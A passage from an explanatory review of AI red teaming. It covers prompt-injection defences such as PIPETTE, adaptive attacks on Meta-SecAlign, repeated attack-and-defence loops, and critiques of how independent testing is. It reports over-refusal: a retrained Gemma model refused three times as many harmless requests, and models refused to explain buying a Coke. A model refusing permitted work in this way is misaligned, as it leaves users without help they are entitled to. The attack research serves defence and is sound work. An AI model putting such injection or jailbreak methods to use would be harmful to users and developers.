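Each change in benign utility was a difference of one task, so the training had almost no effect on these agents in ordinary use. On Qwen3.6-27B, a rival defence called SecOPD still let 30% of attacks through and lowered benign utility to 84.5%. For Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues tested the full system only against static attacks, whose average success rate fell from 33.3% to 0.5%.

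The adaptive attacks were fairly weak, however. They used an attacking model with 4 billion parameters against targets of up to 27 billion, and stopped after about 250 attempts per task pair. Anvil needed thousands of requests to get through Anthropic's improved classifiers, so a search that stops after 250 may miss attacks that would succeed. The attacking model also had no instructions about how PIPETTE works, although He and colleagues assume that a real attacker would know.

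Attacks on Meta-SecAlign suggest how much results depend on the attacker. Nasr and colleagues broke it 96% of the time on AgentDojo. When He and colleagues used the same type of search on the same benchmark, they succeeded 12.5% of the time. Part of the difference may be due to the agent they attacked, Llama-8B, which their search hijacked on only 17.5% of pairs even without a defence. But if their search understated Meta-SecAlign's weakness, it may have understated PIPETTE's as well.

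The researchers picked 40 test pairs on which simple attacks had already beaten an undefended Qwen3-4B, so the results are a stress test and may overstate the attacks' success rate on ordinary tasks. But the training tasks come from an extension of AgentDojo that shares some of its tools and has injections with similar aims, so an agent facing unfamiliar tools might do worse.

### Repeating the loop

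PIPETTE also stops after one round, in which its red side attacks the original agent and its blue side trains on the results. He and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot reveal weaknesses that appear only in the hardened agent. They suspect a second round would be hard to start, because an attacker that almost never succeeds has almost nothing to learn from.

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) repeated the attack-and-defense loop for 12 rounds, rewarding the attacker only for success. By the end, the attacks on any one harmful request were only about 62% as varied as at the start. The attacker's median success rate against the current defender also rose, from 4% in its first three updates to 40% in its last three, even though the defender trained after every round.

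Others have had better results from repetition. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that an attacker trained alone settled into a few patterns, while one trained with its defender stayed varied. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that training against several defenders at once made attacks more diverse and the defenders more robust in held-out tests. The difference may be due to Tava's use of a single defender and a reward based only on success. Tava also measured variety by comparing the texts of the attacks, a kind of measure that He and colleagues consider unreliable. Still, repeating the loop evidently does not produce variety by itself, so developers who want varied attacks have to design for them.

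### What a repair costs

Adversarial training can also make a model worse at its ordinary tasks. In the comparison of RL-Hammer and PISmith, fewer attacks got through when the agent was trained with supervised fine-tuning, but this training also lowered Qwen3-4B's benign utility from 62% to around 50%, and Llama-8B's from 40% to about 16%. The agent may have seemed safer partly because it was less capable, since an agent that rarely finishes the user's task may rarely finish the attacker's either.

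Yin and colleagues tested eight defences against prompt injection and found that none both stayed highly useful and resisted adaptive attacks. PIPETTE's results suggest this conflict isn't inevitable. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, which trains an attacker and a defender against each other, also reports a defender that became both more helpful and harder to attack. Anthropic's classifiers refused fewer harmless requests as they improved. In each case, the developers treated usefulness as a goal of the repair and measured it.

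Measuring needless refusals does not always prevent them. Skye and Eam had an AI agent retrain a Gemma model to raise a combined score that rewarded safe answers, helpful answers and few needless refusals. The retrained model became much safer and scored 93.3 on the held-out questions, compared with 79.5 for Google's official release, but it refused three times as many harmless requests. The gain in safety outweighed the extra refusals in the combined score.

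Skye and Eam set a separate limit on such refusals, which no combined score could override, but the repaired model stayed within it only on the questions the agent had practised on.

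## The case that the loop leaves out social harms and independent scrutiny

A developer chooses which failures to look for, who looks for them and which to fix, even when it runs the loop of attack and repair well. Some critics think this makes the loop too narrow. They want developers to consider harm to society as well as attacks on a model. They also want people outside the company to help decide what counts as harm and to check whether the company has dealt with it.

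### Violet teaming

Aviv Ovadya, a researcher who was on the red team for OpenAI's GPT-4, was promoting "violet teaming" in March 2023, the month the model came out. He explained in a Marketplace podcast interview, *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*, that traditional red teaming mostly protects the system that the testers attack. But people can also use a capable language model to damage things outside it, such as public institutions and public trust. A violet team would look for these harms and use the same technology to build defences against them.

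Ovadya's example is fraud and manipulation. A purple team that found GPT-4 willing to write scam emails would train it to refuse. A violet team would also help someone, perhaps an email provider, use GPT-4 to detect scams in incoming messages. Ovadya wants developers to give the builders of such tools access to a model before its release where possible. A scam detector can still catch emails written with another company's model, which GPT-4's refusals can't prevent.

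Titus and Russell (2023), in *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to biosecurity. AI models can help design proteins and DNA, so somebody could use them to design a dangerous pathogen. Titus and Russell propose that the model check for signs of danger while it generates a sequence, instead of having the finished design screened. One such sign is how easily a pathogen would spread. They would then compare the constrained model with an unconstrained one, to see whether the constrained model was less useful for causing harm and still reliable for ordinary protein engineering.

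This check is close to what a purple team already does. Anthropic's classifiers also inspect an answer as Claude writes it, and the company measures how much they burden harmless users. Titus and Russell mostly add a wider view of the system. They want developers to plan for social benefit from the design stage, and to study both the model and the people who will use it, including how those people's laboratories work. Ovadya's addition is more distinctive because the defences belong to people other than the developer.

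Neither proposal comes with test results, and results would be hard to get for the broadest harms. A purple team can repeat an attack an hour after a repair, but nobody can recreate a loss of public trust to see whether a new defence would have prevented it. A team could test a scam detector on sample messages, but the test would not show whether fewer people were losing money.

### What critics found in practice

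*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 104 research papers and public accounts of six red teaming exercises, including OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat and a public event at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. The review found no agreement on what red teaming should cover, who should do it or what to report afterwards.

Only three of the six accounts gave examples of the harmful behaviour testers found. Developers often gave few details of their repairs and had no common standard for reporting the results, so outsiders often couldn't tell whether a repair had worked. The choice of testers also affected the findings. Members of the public and paid crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to pick easy attacks, which may have left harder ones untried. In two other exercises, testing lasted six or seven months before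 release.

All six exercises found problems, but no developer withheld its model as a result. Feffer and colleagues suspect that a company's own testers may never recommend withholding a model because of conflicts of interest, while outsiders who might recommend it have no power to enforce it. But a developer that cancelled a release might never publish its tests, so six published cases can't show how often red teaming stops a release.

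These exercises took place in 2023 or earlier, and reporting has since improved in places. Anthropic, for example, has published before-and-after figures for several repairs, but it still chooses what to publish. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*, complain that regulators rely on red teaming even though the public knows very little about how testers do the work.

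For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events. Testers hired from outside said companies rarely told them what had happened to their findings. One knew the developer might use the team's prompts to update its safety filters, but never learned whether anything had changed. Purple teaming would address this complaint directly, since the testers are present when the developer makes the repair.

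It might not address another of their findings. Companies usually require hired testers to sign confidentiality agreements, and some testers didn't report a safety issue even to the company that had hired them, because doing so might have stopped them from discussing it publicly later. The interviews can't show how common this is, but when it happens, the developer never gets the chance to fix the issue.

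The organisers of one of the three events, held in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, called it purple teaming, by which they meant people exploring a model together, not a developer repairing it and testing it again. Participants tried the model on tasks such as planning a business. One asked about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black community in Georgia that now lies under a reservoir, and the model could not answer. The model failed because it lacked the knowledge, not because someone attacked it, so a stricter filter would not have helped.

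Ordinary use can do harm too. Singh and colleagues cite the case of Jake Moffatt, who booked flights after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Red teamers deliberately behave unlike ordinary customers, so an attack success rate would not have predicted how often customers got such answers.

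### Testing the whole system

Moffatt's problem arose from how an airline used a chatbot, and other failures begin before a model exists. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) therefore calls for red teams to examine the whole system, from first idea to retirement. It divides the system's life into seven stages, each with its own questions. The table gives some examples.

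| Stage | What a red team might ask |
|---|---|
| Inception | Does this problem need AI at all? |
| Design | Might people rely on the system too much? |
| Data | Which groups do the data leave out? |
| Development | Could somebody tamper with the outside code it uses? |
| Deployment | What happens if an update fails? |
| Maintenance | Is the system slowly getting worse? |
| Retirement | What happens to the stored data and the remaining users? |

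This is a different and much larger job than attacking a model. The defenders can retrain a model that gives bad advice, but if the answer to the first question is no, the fix is to cancel the project, which is a decision for managers.

Majumdar and colleagues accept the joint loop. They want a dedicated blue team to work with the red team throughout, and somebody to check that each repair causes no new problems. Without both, they argue, red teaming is only a performance. Their paper is a proposal without new data, and they acknowledge that methods from computer security may not transfer to AI. The paper is also not fully independent of the report by Singh and colleagues, because Majumdar and Pendleton belong to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit that co-produced that report and helped host the DEF CON event.

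### Who decides what counts as a failure

In computer security, the owner's policy usually settles what counts as a breach. If a company allows only its payroll staff to open the salary files and an outsider opens them, the red and blue teams will agree that the defence has failed. People disagree much more about what an AI model should refuse to write.

Feffer and colleagues sorted the 104 papers by whether people agree about the risk. Of these, 69 dealt only with disputed risks, such as hate speech, which has many definitions. Another 19 dealt only with risks the researchers considered undisputed, such as leaking private information, while 14 covered both kinds and two covered neither. The researchers counted instructions for building a bomb as a disputed risk, partly because similar information is on Wikipedia, but many developers would disagree.

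They concluded that researchers spend too much effort on disputed risks, which takes attention from the undisputed ones and encourages over-refusal. One study they cite found models refusing to explain how to buy a can of Coke. Their conclusion conflicts with Ovadya's view that developers should pay more attention to broad social harms, which people are most likely to dispute.

Google's Gemini shows how a disputed repair can go wrong. In February 2024, it produced images of Nazi-era German soldiers as people of several races. The usual explanation is that Google had been adding words about diversity to users' requests without telling them, so that pictures of chief executives, for example, would not all show white men. A purple team that repeated the request for chief executives would have recorded a success. Some people objected to the repair's aim, and testing could not have settled that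 argument. But Google admitted that the soldiers were a mistake, and a retest that included historical scenes could have caught it.

Even when nobody disputes the harm, the developer's definition of success affects the score. For example, Anthropic rejected most of the successes that outside experts reported in its cybersecurity tests.

The usual response is to agree on definitions before testing starts. Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) advises that red teaming works better when organisers have defined the flaws they are looking for. Feffer and colleagues list questions for this purpose, including how much risk is acceptable, who will fix the flaws and how to judge whether the fixes worked.

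However, defining harms in advance can narrow what testers look for. The DEF CON organisers gave participants 21 categories of harm, and one practitioner told Singh and colleagues that testers with such a list tend to rely on it, even when they are free to look elsewhere. It therefore makes sense to let testers search freely first, then settle the definitions before measuring how well a repair works.

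Even if the developer and its testers agree on a definition, the public might reject it. Ovadya suggests asking a representative sample of the people affected to decide where the limits should be. Meta tried small assemblies of this kind in five countries, but they discussed climate misinformation on Facebook, so they are weak evidence that the method would work for AI models.

A narrow loop can still repair real faults. A developer doesn't need a theory of fairness to stop an agent from sending a user's files to a stranger. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that other tests seemed to have missed. Data & Society accepts that red teaming can find and help to fix vulnerabilities, but objects to treating it as a substitute for regulation and public participation.

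### Whether a joint red team stays independent

A red team that works beside the defenders every day may come to share their assumptions. It may test the attacks they expect, or avoid findings that would embarrass colleagues or delay a release.

Security writers knew about this risk long before AI red teaming. Singh and colleagues draw on Micah Zenko's book *Red Team* (2015), which describes red teaming as a balance between "institutional capture and institutional irrelevance". A team too close to an organisation stops challenging it, while one too distant doesn't understand it well enough to be useful. Purple teaming reduces the danger of irrelevance but presumably increases that of capture.

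Zenko also describes organisations that rigged their tests, for instance by taking certain machines offline before the testers arrived. An AI developer could similarly give testers a version with stricter filters than customers get. Keeping the red and blue teams apart would not prevent this, because the developer controls what the red team is allowed to attack.

Close cooperation helps testing as well as repair. Crowe's *Purple Teaming*, a consultancy's guide, notes that a red team with no knowledge of the defences can spend much of its time getting past the first one. If the defenders explain what they have installed, the red team has more time to look for deeper weaknesses.

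Outside testers can also cooperate closely with a developer. The government teams that attacked Anthropic's classifiers did so without depending on the company for their jobs. Private testers are less independent if the developer pays them. One person interviewed by Singh and colleagues suggested paying them from public funds and charitable foundations instead. Testers who work without a developer's permission avoid this conflict of interest, but as of early 2025 US law did not protect them, and they risked losing their accounts or being sued.

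Another remedy is to run separate, unannounced tests, as EU rules require of large banks before the red and blue teams may work together. For AI, surprise would matter mainly for the staff who watch for misuse, since they might be more alert if they expected a test. A filter works the same way whether or not the test is announced, but its developer can train it on attacks the developer expects. An independent test of a filter therefore depends more on keeping the attacks secret than on hiding the date.

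No one knows how much independence a joint red team loses. None of these critics compared a joint team with a separate one on the same AI model, so their case relies on interviews, examples from other fields and reasoning about incentives. A developer could run the comparison by giving two equally skilled teams the same model and the same amount of time, with only one working alongside the defenders. Serious failures found only by the separate team would be direct evidence for the critics.
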